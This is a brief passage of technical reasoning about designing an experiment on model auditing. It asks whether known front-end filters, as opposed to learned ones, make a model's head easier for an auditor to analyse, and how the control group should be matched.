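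The mathematics predicts a clear benefit only for details the front end erases, because an auditor can exclude any rule that depends on them without studying the head. For preserved details, known filters would help only if their labels made the head easier to analyse. The control group should also receive the frequency responses of its learned first layer. Otherwise the experiment would measure the value of having a description of the filters, which an auditor can have even when the filters weren't specified in advance.
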